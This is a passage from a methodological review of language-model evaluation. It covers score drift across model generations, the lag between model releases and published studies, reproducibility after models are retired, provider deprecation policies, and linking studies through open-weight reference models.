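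Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next. Some change would appear by chance even if the models were equally good. To estimate how much, Fan and colleagues pooled the three generations' results for each benchmark and template, then simulated 5,000 sets of scores in which all three generations had the same chance of answering correctly. The average change in these simulations was 2.2 points, so the observed changes were 3.6 times as large on average.

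The average does not show the large differences between the four lines, which can be calculated from the published scores. Each line has ten changes, two for each benchmark.

| Line | Average change | Largest change | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 8.6 points | +15.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Qwen | 11.3 points | −26.6 | 7 of 10 |
| Mistral | 3.7 points | +6.5 | 4 of 10 |
| Gemma | 8.3 points | +34.7 | 5 of 10 |

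Altogether, 19 of the 40 scores fell, so a newer generation was almost as likely to do worse as better. Mistral's scores changed much less than the others. Its three models all have seven billion parameters and are numbered 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which suggests smaller updates. However, four model lines are too few to show that the size of an update predicts how much scores change.

Fan and colleagues advise reporting every score with the exact model snapshot and test date, and testing again after each "materially new release". They count any change in a model's parameters, tokenizer, chat template, size or training as an assistant as such a release. They decline to recommend a fixed interval in months, because the gaps between the releases were so uneven. The advice is sensible, but the 8-point figure shouldn't be applied to other models. None of the 12 models tested had more than 12 billion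 parameters, and all ran in compressed form. Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions, and the labels in two of those came from simple rules.

Some of the changes may also come from the test set-up. Every model had only 64 tokens for its reply, even under the template that encouraged step-by-step reasoning, and the grader for that template took the last option letter in the reply. A wordier model could run out of tokens and have a letter from the middle of its reasoning counted as its answer. This might explain part of Qwen's 26.6-point fall in truthfulness, but Fan and colleagues kept only totals, so nobody can check the individual answers. One of the eight comparisons between generations actually compares model sizes, because the two Yi models came out at the same time.

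The study reports how scores changed between versions, not whether the drop in scores under a perturbation changed. It is good evidence against assuming that an old score holds for a new version, but only indirect evidence about whether robustness findings carry over.

### Re-running older studies on newer models

Several researchers have repeated their own or others' experiments on newer models, and their design choices are as instructive as their results.

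Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, first tested eight models in mid-2024. In one experiment, the models saw ten past predictions each from a human expert and an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and bet $100 on one of the two predictors. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The choice shouldn't depend on whether the better predictor is labeled "human" or "algorithm", so this is a kind of robustness test. In 2024, the label had a large effect. According to the study's regression, a smaller model had about a 78% chance of picking the better predictor on a typical task when it was the algorithm, but only 31% when it was the human.

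Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, and these chances rose to 98% and 93%. The gap shrank from about 47 percentage points to 5, but in log-odds it fell only from 2.04 to 1.46. Much of the apparent improvement in robustness came from models getting better at the task, which left little room for the label to harm performance. The remaining effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), but that does not show it had disappeared.

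In the other experiment, the models rated how much they trusted each predictor, without seeing any results. All eight models in 2024 trusted the human more, by 5 to 31 points out of 100 on average. In 2026 the average gap was close to zero, and all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than expected by chance. The direction of the preference had therefore partly reversed in about 18 months. As in 2024, the smaller models were more inclined than the larger ones to favour the human.

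Bo and colleagues named the exact model snapshots used in the new run and kept the same tasks, so most of the comparison is easy to follow. But they ran only the newer models in 2026. Rerunning a few of the 2024 models alongside them would have shown whether the old results still appeared under the same conditions.

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked models whether someone had broken a rule, for instance by bringing a guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs. Some prompts added that the model had only four seconds to answer, and others that it must reflect for 15 seconds. People rely more on the wording of a rule when they have time to reflect. The models could output only a single token either way, so the time instruction should have made no difference. It affected Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus but not GPT-4o or Llama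 3.2 90B. It affected all four models in a second set (Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini).

The second set of models was newer but also mostly small and cheap, so the apparent loss of robustness over time could be due to size rather than release date. The second experiment also used several system prompts and answer scales, and ran each model about eight times as often. The extra data could reveal effects that the first experiment would have missed, so the reminder may have affected GPT-4o more than it seemed to. To separate date from size, a tester would need a small and a large model from each period, ideally from the same family, with the same number of runs for each. Nunes and colleagues also recommend comparing sizes within families.

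Sometimes re-running a test on newer models shows no improvement. In 2025, Heather Renze used OpenAI models to write 366 daily anecdotes about her life, without giving them her records. An audit could confirm the central scene of only 12. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), Renze had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 write new entries for 60 of those days from the same written inputs. The failure rate was 98.3% for the 2025 entries on those days and 100% for both new models. With 60 entries per model, the data rule out a success rate above about 6% for either new model.

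The result is clear, but the task left little room for improvement. A better model has no information about what happened to a private person on a particular day, although it could avoid inventing something. GPT-5.4's failure rate fell to 83.3% when it received excerpts from the records and an instruction to use only confirmed material.

Renze reports two further weaknesses. The 2025 entries came from ten days of guided chat and the 2026 entries from single requests, so the method changed along with the model. The AI agent that generated the 2026 entries was also their first rater, and its ratings weren't blind to which model had written each one. Renze discarded those ratings and started again with blind raters, whose labels matched the discarded ones only 74% of the time. But a different rater judged the 2025 entries in a separate batch. It would have been better to have the same raters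 judge all the entries, shuffled together.

The well-known finding that irrelevant text in a question can mislead a model seems to have lasted longer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, and the irrelevant passage still lowered accuracy. Models with no reasoning mode lost an estimated 2.6 points more than models that reason by default, with a 95% interval from about 3 points less to 9 points more, so reasoning may well help by several points. The paper concludes that reasoning "confers no protection", but showing that it makes no difference would require an equivalence test.

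### When to test again

A new snapshot is the clearest reason to repeat a test, including when an undated model name starts to point to a different snapshot. Fan and colleagues see no need to repeat the test if a provider republishes identical parameters under a new name, as long as the settings and the software around the model are also unchanged.

A changed reasoning default is also a good reason to retest, even if the snapshot stays the same. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) compared fast and thinking modes on eye charts, with two prompt wordings. In thinking mode, the share of charts on which GPT gave the same answer to both wordings rose from 92% to 100%, but Gemini's fell from 75% to 50%, so the setting alone doesn't predict the direction of the change. In a further experiment by Nunes and colleagues, reasoning effort clearly changed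 the judgments of two of five models, so a short pilot may be enough to show whether a full test is necessary.

A new system prompt can make an effect appear or disappear. The time-pressure effect that Nunes and colleagues found in Qwen 3 was significant in only two of the six subsets into which they divided the data by system prompt and answer scale. Some of that is due to the smaller samples, but an organisation that rewrites its system prompt should repeat the tests it relies on, even if the developer has changed nothing.

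After a change in safeguards, the tester should repeat both the attacks and some ordinary tasks. GPT-3.5's November snapshot would have passed a check limited to jailbreaks. The tester should also count refusals, because a stricter filter can lower the attack success rate while also blocking legitimate requests. Filters often sit outside the model, so they can change while the snapshot name stays the same.

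Providers don't announce every change, but running a few hundred fixed questions each week, with and without the perturbation, on the version people actually use can help detect unannounced ones. The first couple of months show how much the results normally vary. If any result outside the usual 95% range counts as a sign of change, a year of weekly tests will produce two or three false alarms. A threshold of three standard deviations would produce about one every seven years, but would miss smaller changes. After an alarm, the next step is to run the full side-by-side test, if the old snapshot is still available.

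## How old the tested models are when studies appear

Several researchers have measured how old or outdated the models in published studies are. Their counts cover language model evaluations in general, many of them in medicine, and there seems to be no such count for robustness studies alone.

The closest evidence on the age of tested models is a review of security research, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), although it didn't record how old the models were. It covers all 72 papers centred on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half of these papers studied the security or safety of the models themselves. Of the 72, 47.2% drew at least some conclusions that went beyond the tested models without enough evidence, and 73.6% didn't identify the model precisely.

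They also showed why it matters to identify models precisely. They gave several OpenAI snapshots a secret key, told them to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts, and the January 2024 snapshot revealed it in 16.1%.

Some recent robustness papers test old models. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026) tested seven open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, chosen to cover those used in recent jailbreak research. This makes the results easier to compare with earlier ones, but if everyone chooses models this way, the same old models stay in the literature for years. *SoK* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, compares itself with 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys and criticizes many of them for covering few models and risking "outdated or incomplete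 insights". These are only examples, so the general counts remain the best guide to the size of the problem.

### Age at publication

Evaluation lag is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) measured this lag for 1,845 publications from January 2023 to late November 2026. About 88% were journal articles, and most of the rest were preprints, which authors post online before peer review. When a study tested several models, Gabashvili measured the lag from the newest one's release.

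| Year | Median age of newest model | Oldest tenth of publications | Appeared after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 365 days or more | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 654 days or more | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 996 days or more | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 531 days | 1,295 days or more | 97.0% |

Some of the increase after 2023 was inevitable, because ChatGPT only came out at the end of November 2022 and few studies from 2023 could have tested a much older chat model. Gabashvili's sources also changed, from existing systematic reviews for nearly all the 2023 and 2024 papers to new searches for nearly all the 2026 papers. This change doesn't seem to explain the small fall in the median between 2025 and 2026, since the median also fell among only the papers found through searches (from 537 to 523 days).

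The median age of the newest model in each study has levelled off, but among the studies with the oldest models, that age has risen a lot. In a tenth of the 2026 publications, even the newest model was at least three and a half years old, roughly as old as the original ChatGPT.

The last column kept rising because developers now release models more often, so a model of a given age is more likely to have a successor. Gabashvili counted a later model from the same developer as a successor if it appeared to follow the tested one, whether or not it was better at the task.

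Gabashvili cites a similar lag found by Kim, Landman and Sundaram in 5,343 medical publications, where the newest model in each was a median of 14.2 months old. The median for the health-related papers in Gabashvili's own collection was the same. The two collections probably overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

### Why the lag has grown

The average lag between a model's release and the studies that test it grows unless researchers move to newer models. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) estimated this lag from 5,775 records in PubMed, a database of medical research, whose title or abstract named a model family with a known release date. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the second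 quarter of 2026. It grew by an average of 0.329 quarters every quarter, compared with the full quarter it would have grown if researchers had kept testing the same models.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared this with a counterfactual in which researchers never changed which model families they tested. They kept each family's share of the papers at its 2023 level and let only the average lag within each family change as it actually had. The mean lag would then have grown by 0.753 quarters every quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. (It would have grown by less than a full quarter because some families, such as GPT-4, continued to receive new versions.) The share of the growth that researchers avoided by moving to newer families is therefore

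1 − 0.329/0.753, or about 56%

with a 95% interval from 50% to 65%. Medical researchers did switch to newer models, but only a little over half as fast as they would have needed to for the lag to stay constant.

The true lag is probably longer, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues assumed that a paper naming GPT-4 had used the latest version available when the paper appeared. If every study had instead used the earliest version of the family it named, the mean lag would have grown about twice as fast.

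### Why randomised trials test older models

Randomised trials, which doctors usually consider the strongest evidence, tested the oldest models of any kind of original study. These trials assign people or cases at random to different conditions, such as working with or without a model's help. The median trial appeared 21 months after the release of the newest model it tested, compared with three months for the median preprint.

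Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the choice of model does more to explain why randomised trials test older models than the time trials take, which is often one to two years. They call a model family discontinued if it had no new release in 2024 or later. In 62% of the randomised trials that named a model, the newest one came from a discontinued family, usually that of GPT-3.5 and the original ChatGPT. For preprints the figure was 16%. Among studies of families still in development, trials lagged other studies by only 0.02 quarters (95% interval −0.50 to 0.55).

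The comparison shows that the gap comes almost entirely from trials of discontinued families, but those models may have been current when the trials began. A team that began a trial with ChatGPT in early 2023 chose a current model, and if the trial took two years, the family was discontinued by the time the results appeared. A trial could therefore be in the discontinued group because it took a long time to complete.

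The method also understates delays in the other group. It assumes that these trials used the latest version available at publication, so a two-year trial that used the first version of GPT-4 would appear to have almost no lag. Only 22 trials named a family still in development, and half of those named GPT-4. It is still unclear how much of the delay comes from choosing old models and how much from the length of the trials.

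### Distance from the frontier

Age is an incomplete measure because models released on the same day, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and the less capable Claude 3 Sonnet, can differ widely in capability. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) therefore measured how far the tested models were behind the most capable model of the time. They identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding, most of them published between January 2022 and March 2026.

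Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. The research group Epoch AI sets GPT-5 at 150, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

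Among the 12,668 papers for which a gap could be calculated, the median gap between the tested models and the frontier was 10.45 points. A new generation of a model is estimated to gain about 12 points typically, so the median paper tested a model almost a generation behind. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, which makes the gap equivalent to about ten months of progress. The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year, so the models in papers improved only about two thirds as fast as the frontier.

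These figures depend heavily on when researchers tested the models, which most papers don't report. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those gave a testing date. For the rest, they assumed testing happened 180 days before publication, and they repeated the calculation with other delays.

| Papers included | Assumed time from testing to publication | Median gap |
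|---|---|---|
| All with a capability score | None | 14.84 points |
| All with a capability score | 180 days | 10.45 points |
| All with a capability score | 365 days | 3.83 points |
| Only those that state a test date | No assumption needed | 3.52 points |

The assumed delay of 180 days is probably too short. Gringras and Salahshoor chose it because it is close to the typical time between submission and publication, so it leaves no time for analysing the results and writing the paper. A delay nearer to a year would bring the gap close to the 3.52 points found among papers that state their test dates. But those 746 papers may be unusual in other ways. For instance, medical papers were much more likely to give a date than coding papers (28% against 5%).

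The gap at the time of testing shows how up to date the researchers' choice of model was. Readers of a new paper need the gap on the day it appears, which the calculation with no delay roughly gives. By that measure, the median paper was about 15 points behind. The gap was positive and growing under every delay Gringras and Salahshoor tried, so the direction of the finding is much more certain than its size.

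In about 8% of papers from 2025 and early 2026, the most capable model tested was GPT-3.5 or older. Most of these papers listed the model only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5, so some may have tested a newer model. Counting such mentions as whichever model ChatGPT ran at the time lowers the overall median gap only to 9.01 points.

### Old models, cheap models and unreported settings

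Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts, which have different remedies.

Age is one part. A researcher who tested GPT-4 in 2025 could have used a newer model instead.

Another cause is the choice of a cheaper tier, such as GPT-4o-mini when the full GPT-4o was available. To separate this from age, the study compared each tested model with a more capable one from the same family, released within 90 days of it and available at the time of testing. Such a model existed for 4,014 papers, and the median difference was 12.63 points. This median doesn't show how common the problem is, because it leaves out papers with no such model. In most of the 4,014 papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose recorded release dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which puts the pair outside the limit and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

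The last part is that papers often omit model settings. Among papers that tested a model capable of step-by-step reasoning, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether reasoning was on. Among those that tested models able to use tools, 5.6% of full texts stated whether the models had access to any. In a robustness study, these omissions could matter as much as the model's age. In the typo tests described earlier, the reasoning setting clearly changed how much accuracy GPT-5.4 lost. Compression can also matter. Evertz and colleagues found that attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 10% of the time in a lightly compressed version and 32% of the time in the most compressed one.

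Testing a newer model would solve the first problem but not the other two. Even a paper on the current best model is hard to use if it doesn't say how the model was set up.

### How long researchers keep using a model

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) examines how long models remain in use as research tools, for tasks such as classifying documents. It covers 62 models and about 108,500 papers that cite them. Trišović used a language model to determine from the citing sentences whether each paper used a model or only mentioned it.

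Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time during which the yearly number of papers using it stays above half its peak. If use peaks at 400 papers a year, the lifespan is the time spent above 200. With each later release year, a model's lifespan was 23% shorter on average, and its use peaked 27% sooner. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have 46% of its lifespan (0.77³). Models from 2019 typically peaked after four years and models from 2022 after two.

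The exact rate is uncertain. Trišović could estimate a model's lifespan only after its use had peaked, so the analysis leaves out models whose use was still growing at the end of 2025. This biases the sample of newer models towards short lifespans. Excluding the most recent models weakened the trend only modestly, which suggests that this bias isn't the main explanation for it. But the estimates come from fitting a curve to yearly counts, and some models from 2023 have only three counts. A curve of this type passes exactly through any three points, so a good fit is not evidence that the estimate is right. The study also includes no models released after 2023.

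Shorter lifespans are compatible with Gabashvili's finding that the oldest tested models are getting older, because a model's lifespan is measured against its own peak use. For example, use of GPT-3.5 can fall far below half its peak while dozens of papers a year still test nothing newer.

When models stay in use for less time, a robustness study published after the same delay reaches fewer people who still use the model it tested. If most researchers move on after two years, a finding that takes 18 months to appear is directly useful to them for about six months.

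### Conclusions about "AI" in general

Testing an old model is less of a problem if the paper draws conclusions only about that model. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class. A typical example would be the claim that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" when the study tested only GPT-4o-mini without reasoning or tools.

A language model classified the abstracts and flagged about 42% as drawing general conclusions. When checked against 231 papers labelled by two people, it had missed about a quarter of the general conclusions and rarely flagged an abstract wrongly. Correcting for these errors raises the estimate, with a 95% interval of 47.3% to 57.9%. Whether a conclusion counts as general is also a matter of judgment. The estimate is 50.2% with only one labeller's decisions as the standard and 58.6% with only the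 other's.

The odds that an abstract contains such a conclusion rose by about 23% a year. Papers were therefore making more general claims while the models they tested fell further behind.

Gringras and Salahshoor didn't distinguish general claims based on one small model from those based on a dozen leading ones, so their figure of 52.5% isn't the share of papers with unjustified conclusions. Evertz and colleagues did judge whether the evidence supported the generalisation. Their figure of 47.2% is similar, but it comes from a much smaller and older set of papers in a different field.

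Generalizing a robustness finding from the tested models to language models as a whole is another case of the fixed-effect fallacy. The problem gets worse as newer models come out, because even a large random sample of the models available in 2024 would only support a claim about models from 2024.

### Why an old model doesn't make a finding wrong

Gringras and Salahshoor write that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". If a well-run test found that typos lowered GPT-4's score by six points, that remains true of the snapshot tested, even though OpenAI has since released newer models. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many results would change with a newer model.

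They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions about AI had tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions, as one might expect if old models were making AI look worse than it is. They found no clear difference (−0.29 points, 95% interval −0.79 to 0.20). This evidence is only indirect, because the two groups of papers studied different tasks, but it does not support the idea that negative findings are mainly due to outdated models.

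The capability gap is even less informative about robustness. More capable models tend to give more consistent answers to reworded questions, but in the prompt-injection competition described earlier, capability was a poor predictor of resistance to attack. A reader who knows that a tested model was 10 points behind the frontier therefore still can't tell whether current models are easier or harder to attack.

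Many people also have good reasons to use models that aren't the best available. A hospital may run an open-weight model on its own computers to keep patient data private, and a company that handles millions of messages may choose a small model because it is cheap. A study of that small model is what the company needs, although *Frontier Lag* would count the model as far behind. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their analysis with a frontier limited to reasonably cheap models, but didn't, because they needed the price of every model on every test date and had only current prices. The gap they report therefore covers both studies that tested an outdated model by default and studies that had a good reason to test one.

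Findings that explain why a model fails can outlast that model. A finding that typos lower one model's accuracy by six points is likely to go out of date with the next release. But if researchers show that typos do harm by breaking words into unfamiliar tokens, the explanation may apply to any later model that splits text in a similar way. It also gives later testers something specific to check. However, few robustness studies have established a cause convincingly.

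### What faster publication can and can't fix

Peer review accounts for only part of the delay. Gabashvili found submission dates for about a third of the journal articles. In these, the newest model tested was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of 137 more days.

Among articles with usable dates and a known successor to the tested model, 74% were submitted after the successor's release and 92% were published after it. Of those published after the release, 80.6% had also been submitted after it. If journals had published every article on the day they received it, the share published after the successor's release would have fallen only from 92% to 74%.

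In the quarter of articles with the oldest models, the newest models tested were on average 719 days older at publication than those in the quarter with the youngest models. Of that difference, 606 days already existed at submission.

Saving 137 days would still be worthwhile, because at its recent pace the frontier gains nearly five points on the capability index in that time. Authors can save most of it by posting a preprint when they submit. Preprints in Gabashvili's collection tested models that were a median of 218 days old at posting, younger than the models in journal articles were at submission. After adjustment for the year and for how Gabashvili had found the papers, the difference was 109 days. It disappeared in a more detailed analysis that also adjusted for which model each study tested, so it isn't clear that preprint authors work any faster.

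It is also unclear what takes up the time before submission. Researchers may start with an old model, wait for ethical approval, take months to collect data, or submit to several journals in turn. Gabashvili found no clear sign that complex evaluations or those with human graders tested older models, but in 60% of cases couldn't tell who or what had done the grading.

Authors could reduce this part of the delay by choosing the model as late as possible. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model can be replaced. This is fairly easy in a robustness study, because the questions, perturbations and grading can be ready before the model is chosen. Rerunning a few hundred questions on a current model just before submission may take only a day. Authors can also add a newer model during peer review. In 11 of the 556 articles with a submission date, the newest model came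 out after that date, probably because the authors added it during review.

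## When the tested model has been withdrawn

Once a provider has retired a model, outsiders usually can't repeat a published result on it or run it alongside its successor.

After a model has been withdrawn, researchers can still test whether a conclusion about it holds for other models. If a 2024 paper reported that typos lowered GPT-4's accuracy by six points, anyone who has the questions can give them to a current model. But if the current model loses only one point, researchers can't rerun GPT-4 to find out whether the difference comes from the model or from the original test.

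### How many papers lose their model

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched about 61,000 biomedical abstracts for the names of specific language models. They found 8,931 mentions (a paper that used three models counted as three) of the 50 most common models in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Among models with a retirement date, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days (about 18 months).

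Only 2.9% of mentions were of a model already withdrawn at publication, but the share was much higher for some models. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, 16 months after its release, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it (33.1%) appeared after that. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 43 of 101 papers appeared after its retirement.

The overall figure of 41.6% is probably too low. Wolfrath and colleagues treated GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as having no retirement date, so none of the roughly 1,400 mentions of them counted toward that figure. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut both models down on 14 January 2027. Counting all these mentions would raise the share to about 58%, although some of the papers appeared more than two years before that date.

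The count also includes GPT-4 as a single model that retired on 23 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company had already shut down the original snapshot, gpt-4-0314, on 26 March.

### An attempt to repeat published results

Published results can be hard to repeat even when the model is still available. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Sixty-nine used OpenAI models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five of the 18 were complete enough to run.

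Angermeir and colleagues repeated experiments from each of the five papers 15 to 30 times and checked whether the published figures fell within the range of their own results. They partly reproduced two of the papers and could not reproduce the other three. Five papers are too few to estimate how often such results can be reproduced in general.

Withdrawn models were an obstacle in five of the 18 papers. Six papers had missing files, six didn't specify the versions of other software, and five had faults in their code. Some papers had several of these problems. Withdrawal was the only one specific to commercial language models, and Angermeir and colleagues had no way to work around it.

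One of the five papers reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other programming languages. In the new runs, the 95% range was 45.6% to 55.3%. The paper didn't specify which GPT-4 snapshot it used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose gpt-4-0613. They also had to build their own set-up for running the translated programs. It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the model rather than the set-up.

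Another paper proposed adding certain information to prompts to help models summarise code. Most of its experiments used a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo was still available. When Angermeir and colleagues reran the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the added information helped slightly with Java but made summaries of Python and PHP code worse. They suspect that they were using a newer snapshot of the model that needs different prompts.

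Researchers can no longer check either explanation on the same snapshots. OpenAI scheduled gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which Angermeir and colleagues used, for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

### What providers promise

The table shows the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI in early December 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 60 days for publicly released models | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, sometimes only 2 weeks for previews |
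| Recent example | 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| Access after retirement | Claude Opus 3 by request, with no promise for other models | Dedicated capacity in some cases, through the sales team |
| Preservation of weights | For at least the lifetime of the company | No commitment in its deprecation policy |

Researchers can't count on these terms staying the same. Anthropic used to promise at least six months' notice. It gave slightly more for Claude Opus 3 but only 76 days for Claude Sonnet 3.5. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half the minimum in its policy. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI doesn't state there whether such a reason applied.

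Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027, a year after its release. Researchers planning a long study can use these dates to choose a model that is likely to still be available when they publish.

A model can disappear from one service before another. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 11 months before the shutdown date in the API. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models on the services they operate, so those dates are worth checking before concluding that a model is unavailable.

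Providers can withdraw settings too. The 21 October 2026 version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts a temperature. Earlier versions still do, but for Claude 4.7 and later models they reject any value except the default. Someone who tested Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0 can repeat the test through an earlier API version until the model retires, but can't run its successor, Opus 5.5, at that temperature. The best solution is to run the old model at both its original temperature and the default, and compare the successor with the old model's default runs.

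### Access to retired models

Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model. It could therefore bring a withdrawn model back, but keeping the weights doesn't help outside researchers until it does. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number.

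Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app and, by request, through the API, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company intends to grant these requests liberally, so researchers may still be able to check some older results, such as the effect of time pressure that Nunes and colleagues found in this model.

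OpenAI's dedicated capacity is a commercial arrangement and may be too expensive for most academic researchers. Providers could instead reopen a retired model for a week each year so that researchers could submit their tests together, which would probably be much cheaper for the providers. Neither company's policy mentions such a scheme.

### Running old and new models together before the deadline

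Two models are much easier to compare while both are available. Claude Opus 4.5, which appears in *Brittlebench* and the 2026 prompt-injection competition, retires on 22 January 2027, so researchers can run it alongside Opus 5.5 only until then.

Running both models roughly doubles the cost of a test, and 60 days is a short time to find the money and staff. It is too short for many studies that need ethical approval or human graders. Testers can reduce this pressure by keeping the questions and software ready and running the comparison when the successor comes out, without waiting for a retirement notice.

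If money is short, most of it should go to running the old model, because the tester can run the new one again. It is best spent on repeated runs, extra prompt wordings and any perturbations the tester might want to study later. Human graders can label the answers after the old model is withdrawn.

### Keeping every answer

If a withdrawn model's answers were saved, researchers can still score them with a better grader or analyze them differently, as Sarkar did when auditing a ranking.

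Grading a withdrawn model's saved answers together with a new model's answers to the same questions only partly replaces a side-by-side test, because other things, such as the software around the model, may have changed in the meantime. Saved answers also can't show how the old model would have responded to a new question or a new kind of typo.

Storing a model's answers costs little. In the earlier example of a typo test, six models each answered 5,000 questions twice, for a total of 60,000 answers. At about two kilobytes each, these would take up 120 megabytes, though long reasoning would need more. The archive should include the altered questions themselves, because a script that inserts typos at random may produce different ones next time.

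Publishing the archive can be harder. Answers to successful jailbreaks may contain dangerous instructions, and medical prompts may contain private information, so some archives need restricted access. Openly published questions can also end up in later models' training data, which would make the test less useful.

Researchers should keep their own copies of everything they store with a model provider. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its evaluation dashboard for shutdown on 30 November 2026, along with the prompts that developers had stored for reuse.

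### Linking two studies through a reference model

A reference model is one that researchers include in many studies so that they can compare the results. An open-weight model suits this purpose because anyone can keep a copy.

Suppose a 2024 study measured the effect of typos on model A, which the provider has since withdrawn, and a 2026 study measured the effect on model B. The open-weight model R is the only model that both studies tested.

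| Model | Accuracy loss in the 2024 study | Accuracy loss in the 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| A (withdrawn) | 6 points | Not tested |
| B | Not tested | 5 points |
| R (reference) | 4 points | 8 points |

R, which was tested in both studies, lost twice as much in 2026, so the later test was probably harsher. The raw losses of 6 points for A and 5 for B therefore probably understate the difference between the two models. A lost 2 points more than R did in the same study, while B lost 3 points less, so the estimated difference is 2 + 3 = 5 points in B's favour.

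This estimate is less precise than a direct comparison because it combines four measurements instead of two. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.5 points and the errors are unrelated, the estimate has a standard error of √(4 × 0.5²), or 1 point. Its 95% interval then runs from about 3 to 7 points. A direct comparison would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the indirect estimate would need about twice as many questions per model to match it.

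The link also depends on the assumption that the harsher test would have added 4 points to A's loss, as it did to R's. If the test had instead doubled A's loss, A would have lost 12 points in 2026 and the difference would be 7 points.

This assumption can fail badly when the two studies use different kinds of perturbation. In *Brittlebench*, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.9 points less than Llama 3.1 8B from word-level changes, but 19.7 points less from padding. If one study had tested Claude with word-level changes and another had tested it with padding, linking them through Llama would make Claude look about 17 points more robust in the second study, even though the model is the same.

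A second reference model, S, can check the estimate. If S lost 5 points in 2024 and 9 in 2026, comparing A and B through S also gives a difference of 5 points. If S lost 5 and then 6 points, the comparison gives a difference of only 2. The harsher test would then have affected R and S very differently, and neither estimate would be reliable.

The same principle can link many studies at once. Gringras and Salahshoor explain that the Epoch Capabilities Index jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. But a single score can't show that a model handles padding well and typos badly.

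A reference model has to stay exactly the same. Compression alone can change how often attacks succeed, so researchers need to save the weights, tokenizer and chat template, and record how the model was compressed and what software runs it. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend archiving the weights with the paper. Relying on a hosting service is risky even for open models, since Sarkar lost access to open models that ran on a provider's servers.

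Running an open-weight model also takes suitable hardware, and a small one may score close to guessing on questions hard enough to challenge a frontier model. Its drop in score from typos would then be a poor measure of how harsh the test was. A mid-sized model that does reasonably well on the clean questions is a better choice. About half of the 85 papers Angermeir and colleagues examined had no comparison with an open model.

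### What to record

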